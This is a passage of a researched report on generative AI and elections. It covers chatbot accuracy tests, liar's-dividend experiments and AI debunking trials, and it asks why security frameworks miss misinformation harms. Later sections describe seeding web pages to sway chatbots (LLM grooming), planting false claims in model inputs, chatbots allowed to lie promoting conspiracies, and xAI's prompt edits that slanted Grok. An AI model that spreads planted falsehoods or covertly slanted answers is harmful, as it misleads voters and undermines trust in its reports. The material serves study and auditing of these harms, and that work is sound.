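| Brennan Center, August 2026 | Election conspiracy theories | About 33% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election news and politics | Nearly 36% |

The choice of questions accounts for some of the variation. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, where old web pages are most likely to mislead. Answer length also matters. If each factual claim has a 98 percent chance of being right and an answer contains 20 of them, the chance of at least one error is about 33 percent. A test that fails an answer for any error will therefore produce a high failure rate even when nearly every claim is true.

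A chatbot's answer can also be accurate but incomplete. States United found no false statements in its 2026 round of testing, down from error rates of 6.9 percent for Google's AI and 8.2 percent for ChatGPT in late 2025. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89 percent of the time. It mentioned the state's official election site in only 39 percent of its answers.

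Chatbots did much better with well-known falsehoods. Norden told Hendrix that every chatbot in the Brennan Center's test disputed every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers kept pushing. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model affirmed a misleading claim more than 4 percent of the time. Fact-checkers have written about claims of rigged voting machines for years, but a county's new deadline for postal ballots may appear on only one official page. This pattern is consistent with data voids causing many of the errors.

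The language gap is also consistent with this. Across all six models, 71 percent of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. GPT-5.5 scored only 7 percentage points lower in Spanish, while three other models scored more than 20 points lower, so developers can evidently narrow the gap.

### Publicity and pollution

Anyone who dislikes chatbots' answers about them can try to change those answers by publishing web pages. Campaigns call this answer-engine optimisation. NOTUS, a political news site, reports that even AI experts don't know exactly how best to do this, and that AI companies say they train their models to resist manipulation. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Run for Something, a progressive group, built a tool to show campaigns what chatbots' answers include and leave out about their candidates.

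Much of this helps voters, because a clear page about a little-known candidate's positions fills a data void. But the BBC found that unscrupulous companies were using planted pages to manipulate chatbots on a massive scale. In May 2026 Google reworded its spam policy, which lets it remove offending sites from search results or rank them lower. The company called the change a clarification.

Publicity can become pollution without stating anything false. Suppose a candidate for county clerk sets up ten websites that pose as independent voter guides and rank that candidate first. A ranking is an opinion, so the sites need not contain any false facts. Yet a chatbot that retrieves them may report that most guides favour the candidate, and the user will mistake one opinion for ten. The same praise on the candidate's own site would mislead nobody about its source. Like AI swarms, the fake guides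 do harm by hiding their author and faking independent support. Even a signed page can mislead users if the chatbot repeats its claims without saying who made them.

Some politicians put pressure on the companies directly. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to AI companies after chatbots ranked Donald Trump poorly on antisemitism, and gave them until 23 July to explain, according to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*. Two experts on free speech law told Platformer, for *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, that the companies had a strong legal position. They cited NRA v. Vullo, a 2024 Supreme Court case in which the NRA accused a New York regulator of coercing insurers into dropping it as a customer.

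A company might give in anyway to avoid a long dispute, and soften an accurate but unwelcome answer for millions of users. Those users would have no way of knowing, whereas researchers can at least see planted web pages.

### Plain error and deliberate seeding

Plain errors were easy to find in the tests before the midterms. De la Fuente and colleagues recorded mistakes such as dates from past elections and rules that had since changed. The harm from false answers depends partly on how many people ask the question. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot how to vote and 1,000 ask about an obscure rumour that someone has planted. If 12 percent of the voting answers are wrong or outdated, 12,000 people get bad information. Even at NewsGuard's rate of one in three, only about 330 people hear the rumour repeated.

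The numbers of people asking are invented, and the true ratio may be quite different. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would allow a better estimate. The harm also depends on more than how often false claims appear. Accidental errors don't all favour one side, although they can fall more heavily on one group, as in the Spanish results. Someone who plants a claim chooses its target and timing, and a false story about a candidate just before a vote could do more harm than many slightly outdated answers.

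Norden expects most new election rumours to recycle familiar themes, which chatbots already handle well. A false claim about a particular candidate or polling place is harder for them, because there may be no earlier fact-check to draw on. Rickli and Knappe warn that AI swarms could spread synthetic material on such topics before reliable sources respond. If a county is slow to publish its new postal voting deadline, a chatbot may give last year's date by mistake, or repeat a false one posted by a hoaxer, because no official page gives the correct date.

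## Does generative AI make people distrust true information?

Voters who know that chatbots get dates wrong, and that one operator may run a thousand angry accounts, have good reason to be careful. But they may also start to doubt a correct notice from the county. There are good theoretical reasons to expect AI to spread this kind of doubt, though experiments have found less of it than the theory suggests. In one experiment, worry about fakes led people to read a newspaper more often.

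### Why fewer false beliefs can still be a loss

Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. In the earlier example about postal voting, alarming news cut belief in a true statement and in a false polling date by 10 points each, so the gap between them stayed at 40 points. If belief in the true statement had instead fallen by 20 points, the gap would have shrunk to 30, and people would have become worse at telling true from false. Researchers who asked only about the false date would report the same success in both cases.

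When belief in true and false claims falls by the same amount, people can end up judging fewer claims correctly, because most people see more true claims than false ones. Suppose a voter sees 100 claims about an election, 90 of them true. She believes 80 percent of the true claims and 40 percent of the false ones, so she judges 78 correctly (72 true claims accepted and 6 false ones rejected). If she becomes warier and believes 70 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, she rejects one more false claim but also nine more true ones, so she judges only 70 correctly.

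This count treats all claims as equally important, but believing one false polling date may do more harm than doubting nine true news items. The result also depends on the proportion of false claims, since the same wariness would help people on a website full of hoaxes. People may misjudge that proportion. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether teaching people about generative AI helps them tell genuine news from false, cites evidence that internet users see misinformation less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is relatively high.

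### When it makes sense to doubt a real video

Ferrara argues that people may have good reason to trust digital evidence less as fakes become common. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief given new evidence.

Imagine a rumour that officials at a polling place turned voters away. A voter thinks it is 50 percent likely to be true. If it happened, there is an 80 percent chance that a video of it will circulate. If it didn't happen, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody will circulate a fake. The voter then sees a video. The probability that the event happened is now:

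(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.94

Among 200 such rumours, half of them true, the 100 true ones produce 80 genuine videos and the 100 false ones produce 5 fakes, so 80 of the 85 videos are genuine. If 40 percent of the false rumours produce fakes, 80 of the 120 videos are genuine, and seeing a video raises the voter's belief that the rumour is true to only 67 percent.

The last column of the table assumes that the voter accepts whichever conclusion is more likely, and counts how often she would be wrong.

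| False rumours that come with a fake video | Belief after seeing a video | Belief if no video appears | Wrong conclusions in 200 rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 17% | 25 |
| 40% | 67% | 25% | 60 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 100 |

The genuine videos are the same in every row, but the fakes around them make them less useful as evidence. Even a voter who reasons perfectly makes more than twice as many mistakes in the second row as in the first. She also learns less from the absence of a video.

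Ferrara calls the extra effort of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax". Employers already face it when they check expense claims. In 2025, AI-generated receipts became too realistic to spot at a glance, and companies began to use automated detection and to check receipts against other records. Ferrara worries that the burden will be greatest for people without lawyers, specialist tools or official channels, who may struggle to prove true claims.

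Ferrara goes further and suggests that societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence "altogether". The example doesn't support this unless fakes become as common as in the last row, where a video is equally likely to appear whether or not the event took place. In the middle row, a voter who ignored all videos would have to guess, and would be wrong about 100 times in 200 instead of 60. Ignoring them could still make sense for someone who has no time to weigh each one, but that person would lose information.

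The calculation also assumes that the voter knows how common fakes are. People actually have to guess, often from news reports about fakes. If the true rate is 5 percent but a voter assumes it is 40 percent, she will put the probability that a genuine video is real at 67 percent, when it should be 94 percent. Alarm about AI can therefore reduce belief in true evidence even if the number of fakes doesn't increase.

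### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on video can exploit doubt about what is real by claiming the video is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake the "liar's dividend." *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quantifies this as one minus the probability that a recording is genuine. In its example, the dividend is 6 percent when fakes are rare and 33 percent when they are common.

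A detector would reduce it. If software flagged 80 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the genuine videos, 72 genuine videos and 8 fakes would pass. A video that passed would be genuine 90 percent of the time, which leaves a dividend of 10 percent. (Provenance labels, which record where a file came from, could remove the dividend for labelled recordings but would make unlabelled ones look more suspicious.)

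Dismissing real evidence as fake doesn't require generative AI. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, recount how Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes" in 2017, although experts had confirmed them. In the same year Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by talking about fake photos. In Gabon, a video showed the president in good health, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped to set off a failed military coup. The people who denied that video didn't want to believe it, and the president had nothing to gain from their doubt.

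*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, focuses on this second kind of case, in which people reject true material without a liar's prompting. It attributes the rejection to bias, with people using the possibility of a deepfake to dismiss unwelcome facts. If so, they don't doubt every video equally. A voter who doubts only the videos that embarrass her own party will be wrong more often than one would expect from the table, and her errors will favor that party.

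### Does crying fake work?

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The politicians, two from each party, were no longer in office or running for it, so the experiments couldn't affect an ongoing election. Some participants then saw a made-up statement in which the politician called the report misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. The rest saw no response from the politician.

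Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

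Both versions worked against written reports. In the 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of participants refused to support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent when the politician claimed misinformation. The claims mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss, but they also point out that the statements were worded differently. The politician responded to a video by claiming that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder allegation than saying a written story is false.

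Several things could explain the one exception, in 2022. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. The experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger, and used a different pool of participants.

If growing awareness of deepfakes were the reason, the claim that nobody can tell what is true should have gained the most, because it appeals directly to uncertainty. But it still had no clear effect against video, while the claim that appealed to loyalty worked.

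Support for the politician rose, but belief in the scandal didn't fall consistently, which also fits poorly with the idea that the liar's dividend comes from doubt. Some people may have accepted that the politician made the remark and backed the politician anyway, perhaps because they liked the attack on the media. A denial that didn't mention misinformation may have worked about as well, since Schiff and colleagues conclude only that claims of misinformation were "at least as effective" as such denials. Claiming misinformation did win more support than apologizing.

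These experiments therefore give good evidence that lying about a scandal reported in text helps politicians, but much weaker evidence that AI increases that benefit. The last experiment took place in November 2022, before most people could make a convincing fake video at home. People may now be more likely to believe a politician who calls a video a deepfake, but only a new experiment could show this.

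### Do warnings about fakes lower trust in everything?

Schiff and colleagues expected politicians' false claims to damage trust in the media as a whole, but generally found no such effect. That is reassuring, though participants heard only one politician reject one story. Finding out that you can't tell a fake photograph from a real one might damage trust more.

Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, described in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. They randomly assigned some of its readers to material that highlighted how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. This raised the readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations. The drop in trust extended to Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, which most of its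 readers presumably consider reliable.

Campante and colleagues found that the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 percent just after the experiment. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1 percent higher, which they equate to a drop of about one-third in the rate at which subscribers left. These figures imply that only about three subscribers in a hundred would have left anyway.

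The researchers argue that people would turn to a source they trust less than before because a trustworthy outlet becomes more valuable, relative to the alternatives, as misinformation spreads. The polling-place rumour shows how this could work. Suppose that when the rumour is false, a fake video supporting it appears 1 percent of the time in a newspaper that checks videos before publishing them, and 5 percent of the time on social media. Readers should then be 99 percent confident in a video in the newspaper and 94 percent confident in one on social media. If AI raises the fake rates to 2 and 40 percent, those figures become 98 and 67. Readers should trust the newspaper slightly less than before, but its lead over social media has grown from about 5 points to 31.

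This is one of the few results based on real behaviour, and it counts against the prediction that fakes will make people give up on news. It fits another of Ferrara's predictions, that people will rely more on authenticated channels for important information. But the experiment covered only existing readers of one well-known newspaper. People who don't already follow a news source they respect might respond to the same warning by reading less news, or by relying on whichever influencer they like best. The experiment measured visits and subscriptions, so it doesn't show whether readers became better at telling true claims from false ones. The newspaper also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and one of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there, although random assignment makes it harder for such an interest to distort the result.

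The two sets of experiments suggest that worrying about fakes modestly increases general distrust. Neither set followed people through years of repeated warnings. A fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations would matter much more if it recurred with every new scare than if it wore off.

### What trust surveys can't show

Surveys cover longer periods and whole populations, but they can't separate AI's effect from everything else that affects trust. People worried about fabricated news well before they had chatbots. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 89 percent of Americans reported coming across made-up news at least sometimes, and 90 percent said that altered videos and images cause confusion. In *Misinformation in the Age of AI* (2026), the polling company Focaldata places the "initial explosion" of the misinformation debate a decade earlier. High distrust in 2026 is therefore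 not evidence that AI caused it.

Changes in trust over time are also hard to interpret. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 British adults that found evidence of growing use of AI to get political information. If trust in news were to fall over the same period, chatbots might have made people doubt what they read, but people who already distrusted newspapers might equally have turned to chatbots instead. Politicians' attacks on the press, or journalists' own mistakes, could also lower trust while AI use happened to rise. Researchers can't compare Britain in 2026 with an otherwise identical Britain without AI, which is why randomised experiments such as the one in Germany are useful.

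Another weakness of questions about trust is that the right answer depends on what the person trusts. Someone who stops trusting a hoax site has become more discerning, but a survey about trust in "the news" may record only a decline in trust. Such a survey would have shown the German readers turning away from news when they were reading more of it.

### Using persuasion to correct false beliefs

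Chatbots can also change people's minds in ways that make their beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked whether people hold on to conspiracy theories because they have never heard a good enough answer to their own reasons for believing them. A chatbot can give one because it has some information about almost every theory and can respond to whatever evidence a believer finds convincing.

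The experiments involved 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them against it. According to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. Fact-checkers found 99 percent of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. In the large British experiments on political issues, only 81 percent of the chatbots' claims were accurate.

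In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 people to find out why the conversations work, removing one possible cause at a time. The conversations still worked when participants knew beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, when it presented the exchange as a debate, when its replies were half as long, and when the researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them. Only telling the chatbot to persuade without facts or evidence substantially weakened the effect.

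One group in the second experiment talked with the chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers had selected people who rated their belief at 50 or more out of 100, and some of them would have rated it unusually high that day and given a lower number later regardless of what they heard. Comparing the other participants with this group accounts for that drop.

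A single message written for the participant also worked, so a conversation wasn't essential. This seems to conflict with the British finding that conversations persuade people much more than written messages. The single message probably worked because participants had already explained their theory and evidence, so it could answer objections that a chatbot would normally have to draw out. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence, although few people know enough about every theory to do so.

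*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which conspiracy beliefs also fell when participants thought the AI was a human. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, most of this is rational persuasion, since it relies on evidence and works just as well when people know they are talking to an AI.

The method has also worked on beliefs about elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had AI discuss the 2020 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed it had involved fraud. Their confidence in the fraud claims fell more than after an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. The strongest believers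 changed the most, although their confidence also had the furthest to fall.

The AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review of randomised trials by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, combined results of this kind in November 2026. According to Velez and colleagues, it estimated that AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. If belief follows a bell curve, a typical believer would end up with a weaker belief than about two-thirds of the comparison group.

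The original experiments found larger effects, of 0.79 and 1.15, but the conversations haven't necessarily become less effective. Trials may differ in their topics and participants, and a narrow spread of answers among firm believers would inflate the effect size. The pooled figure is a better guide than any single experiment, but it combines only nine trials, and some of the same researchers carried out many of the studies in this field.

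### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can also talk people into believing a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that was allowed to lie. The chatbots substantially raised average belief when they argued for the theory and lowered it when they argued against it. Across several leading models, arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it.

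The people the chatbot misled rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the others did, and reported greater trust in AI. Researchers who took rising trust in a survey as a good sign would have missed that these people had become less accurate.

Debunking a theory did have some advantages over promoting it. Arguments against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguments for it. When participants were asked to write mock social media posts, those who had heard the theory debunked wrote much more accurate ones, while arguments for the theory had little effect on what people wrote. If people behave the same way online, corrections may spread further than falsehoods, though writing a post for researchers carries no social risk.

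The developer's choices mattered a great deal. When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 refused to promote them almost every time. Telling a model to be accurate is also safer than telling it to debunk, because some conspiracies are real. A chatbot that talked people out of every suspicion would lower their belief in true claims as well as false ones, and might not help them tell the two apart.

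Corrective conversations, like the hidden arguments about basic income, can only persuade people who have the conversation. Participants in these trials had agreed to take part and described their beliefs when asked. Someone who is sure that an election was stolen has little reason to ask a chatbot to check, and may be even less willing if they think the company behind it is part of the plot.

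## Why do security frameworks built around breaches overlook these harms?

Security teams have a well-tested routine for deciding what to protect and when to act, but most of it is designed for cases where someone acted without permission. If a chatbot argues for a false conspiracy theory because its owner's instructions allow it to lie, a security team could inspect every server and find nothing wrong.

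### Data can be intact and false

Information security has three traditional goals, called its pillars in *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020). Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means people can get it when they need it. On a county's election website, confidentiality protects voters' private details, integrity protects the published polling date, and availability keeps the site running on Election Day.

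Data can have integrity and still be false. Suppose an election is on 3 November, but the county clerk believes it is on the 4th and enters that date on the page. The page has integrity because an authorised person wrote it and nobody has altered it since. If an intruder broke in and corrected the date, the page would become accurate but lose its integrity. The IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, a glossary entry for the drilling industry, quotes an industrial security standard that defines integrity by whether data values stay constant, not by what they represent or whether their source is trustworthy.

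NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* also includes authenticity, but a platform can confirm only that a post came from a particular account, not that the person behind it is real. If the account belongs to an invented retired bus driver, its posts are still authentic in this sense.

### Where three cases drop out

Security work usually follows a chain from an asset to a weakness, an unauthorised act, an incident and a response. In the Arizona attack, the asset was a state server, and the weakness was a portal that accepted code when it should have accepted only photographs. The unauthorised act was the intruder's upload, which set off an alert. Staff treated it as an incident and responded by shutting the portal.

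For years, American organisations had a 2012 NIST guide to responding to security incidents. Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61* lists its stages as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

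The table follows three cases through the chain.

| Step | Company slants its own system prompt | Fake accounts use ordinary sign-up | Publisher floods the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The chatbot and its prompt | The platform's accounts and servers | The AI company's training data and search results |
| Weakness | Nobody outside reviews the edit | Anyone can open an account | Crawlers collect pages without checking their claims |
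| Unauthorised act | None | Breaks platform rules, but needs no special access | None on the publisher's own site |
| Incident | None | Usually a rule violation | Possibly data poisoning |
| Response | None | Suspend the accounts | Filter out the site or retrain the model |

The slanted prompt involves no unauthorised act, because the company itself approved it. Fake accounts mostly don't involve one either, although a platform could argue that anyone who lies when signing up is using its service without authorisation. The US legal definition of information security that NIST quotes does include protection against unauthorised use. Even so, the platform's data stay intact and its servers keep running. The fake accounts distort other users' picture of what the public thinks, which no company lists among its assets. If the operator had stolen a thousand real people's passwords and published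 the same posts from their accounts, security teams would call it a breach.

Flooding the web with pages meant to influence AI models, known as LLM grooming, partly fits these frameworks. It involves no breach, but security specialists recognise data poisoning as an attack, so LLM grooming can count as an incident if somebody shows that the publisher meant to affect the model and succeeded. The recovery step still fails, because an AI company has no clean copy of the web to restore in the way that the owner of a vandalised website can restore yesterday's backup.

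### Who changed Grok's prompt?

One case shows how much depends on permission. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of Musk's social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok answered with a discussion of attacks on white farmers, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus... was ‘unauthorized’* (2025). It gave other users nearly identical points in reply to questions about baseball and video games.

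xAI explained itself nearly two days after the change. Its statement, most of which IT-Online quotes, gives the cause as an "unauthorised modification" to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, against xAI's policies, and had got around the company's review process for prompt changes.

xAI's statement doesn't identify who made the change, and Gizmodo called it "a real mystery who tinkered with Grok". The company promised checks so that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that an employee did it. CNN reported that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee", but the words it quoted came from Grok's reply to xAI's post. A language model has no information about who edited its prompt unless someone supplies it. CNN asked xAI whether it had suspended or dismissed the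 employee and whether it would name them, but got no answer before publication.

An unapproved edit by an employee is a plausible explanation. Golbeck thought somebody had written the response into Grok's instructions and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa, but that isn't evidence that he ordered the edit. Still, it is hard to treat the explanation as established, because only xAI could investigate and the explanation suited the company. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes a similar explanation from xAI three months earlier. Grok had briefly withheld results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and a co-founder blamed an unapproved change by an employee who had come from OpenAI.

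If xAI's account is right, the May edit was a security incident by the usual standards. A Packt textbook's summary of what NIST counts as an incident includes malicious insiders and the unauthorised use of system privileges. If a manager had approved the same edit, it would not have been a security incident, but Golbeck would have received the same reply about her photograph.

### Approved edits that changed more answers

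xAI did approve other political edits, and the New York Times measured their effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* describes how reporters recreated older versions of Grok by giving the model the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They then asked each version 41 political questions from a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

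By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025), so xAI's control was far from precise. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the 16 May version declined to answer. In June, Musk objected to an answer that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, a finding several studies support, and promised a fix. In early July, the prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok's answer was now that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so the prompt, rather than the model's training, probably caused most of the slant.

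In another case, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The May insertions were crude, and xAI removed them within about a day. The approved edits affected many subjects over several weeks, and a user who asked about political violence saw no odd remark about farmers that might have aroused suspicion. These edits were probably more likely to mislead people, but because they were approved, they involved no loss of integrity in the security sense.

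An approved change can also go wrong by accident. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a 7 July update to its own code. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) attributes these posts to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the episode in May. The error matters because calling a change unauthorised shifts responsibility from the company to an individual.

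After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders examine approved edits as well as unapproved ones. Neumann and colleagues used this record to trace one week of edits. xAI deleted a line allowing politically incorrect claims on 9 July and added a similar one on the 12th. On the 15th it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. But outsiders depend on xAI to keep the record complete. The programmer Simon Willison found that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts didn't appear in the published history.

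Outsiders can also look for changes in a chatbot's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, put the same questions to a chatbot many times before and after a possible change. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measure how similar the two batches are on average. They then repeatedly shuffle the answers between the batches at random. If shuffling rarely produces batches as different as the real ones, the chatbot has probably changed. In a test based on a real Grok 4 prompt, the method correctly classified all 50 comparisons, 37 with an altered prompt and 13 without.

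This test detects approved and unapproved edits equally well, but it only detects changes, so a chatbot that has favoured one party since its release would pass. An auditor who ran it daily at the researchers' 5 percent threshold would also get about 18 false alarms a year. Ordinary upgrades would set it off too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok on abortion and found large differences in what they said and in which users got an answer. Someone still has to judge whether a change is an improvement, a mistake or propaganda.

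### What the security catalogues cover

Security teams rely on shared catalogues of attacks and risks, so that a bank and a hospital can describe the same threat in the same terms. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, publishes two of them. ATT&CK describes how attackers get into computer networks and what they do there, and ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is voluntary guidance on managing the technology's risks, including many that have nothing to do with security.

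| Catalogue | Main subject | Where it deals with false or misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attacks on computer networks | Accounts for invented people, defaced websites and altered data, as parts of an attack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data | Harm to society, as a result of an attack |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Ten risks in applications that use language models | "Misinformation" has its own entry, as does data and model poisoning |
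| NIST AI 600-1 | Twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens | "Information integrity", which includes disinformation campaigns, and confabulation, meaning confident false answers |

These catalogues therefore do recognize the problem. OWASP's misinformation entry doesn't require an attacker. It covers false answers that look credible and users who rely on them too much, so Muse Spark's wrong election date would fit. NIST's profile goes further and treats information integrity and information security as separate risks, evidently because false information can spread while every system remains secure.

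MITRE's two catalogues are narrower because they describe what attackers do. Rushing, Umeokolo and Xu (2025) point out in *Towards Proactive Defense Against Cyber Cognitive Attacks* that ATT&CK includes a technique called "Establish Accounts", which covers creating fake personas. But ATT&CK lists it as preparation for an attack on a network. An influence operation may not need to attack a network at all, because it can start posting as soon as it has the fake accounts.

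None of the four deals well with a company that deliberately slants its own chatbot. OWASP wrote its list for developers who want their product to be accurate. NIST's profile could cover such slanting under information integrity, but organisations that use it assess themselves.

Other specialists also classify misinformation outside security. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, define AI security as protection against unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They place disinformation in a separate group of harmful content, under AI safety. They also rate ATLAS and OWASP "No" for coverage of content safety, which seems too harsh on OWASP given its misinformation entry. Cisco sells security products, and its framework is the only one in the comparison to score "Yes" on every measure. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski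 and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, show a similar division in AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities that lists misinformation under ethics.

Some databases avoid the problem by recording harm instead of breaches. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database, which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system and had recorded about 1,370 by March 2026. It includes Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and classes them as unintentional. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an entry in a similar database, treats a later set of posts as an incident because of the harm they caused. These databases are useful for research, but an entry doesn't oblige a company to do anything, whereas incident-reporting laws can. They also work best for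 offensive posts that anyone can see. A slight slant across millions of private answers leaves no obvious event to report.

### Frameworks for influence without a breach

DISARM adapts ATT&CK's approach to disinformation. It breaks a campaign into tactics, which are the operator's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. For example, making fake images with AI is one technique for producing content. An analyst can describe an operation this way without showing that a breach occurred, so DISARM suits both the fake accounts and the flood of web pages. Shared labels also make it easier for analysts at different companies to compare campaigns.

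However, using a technique listed in a framework doesn't prove wrongdoing. Rushing and colleagues found that DISARM lists dating apps as a channel for reaching people, but an honest candidate might also advertise on one. ATT&CK has this problem to a lesser degree, because installing malware on someone else's server is rarely innocent. DISARM also fits poorly when a company edits its own AI's prompt, since the company doesn't need fake accounts or someone else's audience.

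Cognitive security shifts attention from computers to people's judgement. Allred and colleagues observe that most descriptions of it come from military settings and concern protecting people's thinking from an adversary. They also quote a recent general definition, under which "cognitive assets" are protected from "all forms of unauthorized influence or access". Their own definition depends on whether people use sound information well, and they propose to measure this by what people judge to be true, what they do and what they share. Under this definition, people became less secure if Grok's answers made their judgements less accurate, regardless of who edited its prompt.

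This covers all three cases, but it is much harder for a security team to use. A team can see within minutes that a file has changed, but it would need something like the eight-week field experiment on basic income to find out whether a chatbot has made its users' judgements worse, and even that experiment could barely detect an effect.

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, by the independent researcher Yuksel Aydin (2025), takes a more practical approach and adds trust and autonomy to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Trust means having good reason to believe an AI system's output, for instance because you can trace a claim to its source. Autonomy means keeping your independent judgement when you use the system. Grok's remarks about South Africa would count as a failure of trust whoever had written them, and a chatbot with a hidden aim would threaten autonomy.

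Aydin also tries to put numbers on the risks, using 12,180 trials on seven types of AI system. Each type of attack gets a risk score based on how often it succeeds, adjusted up or down for how well a defence works. In one set of trials, Aydin planted false claims in the material a model was reading. Telling models to verify claims was meant as a defence, but it made the typical result 32 percent worse, which raised the risk score from 5.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

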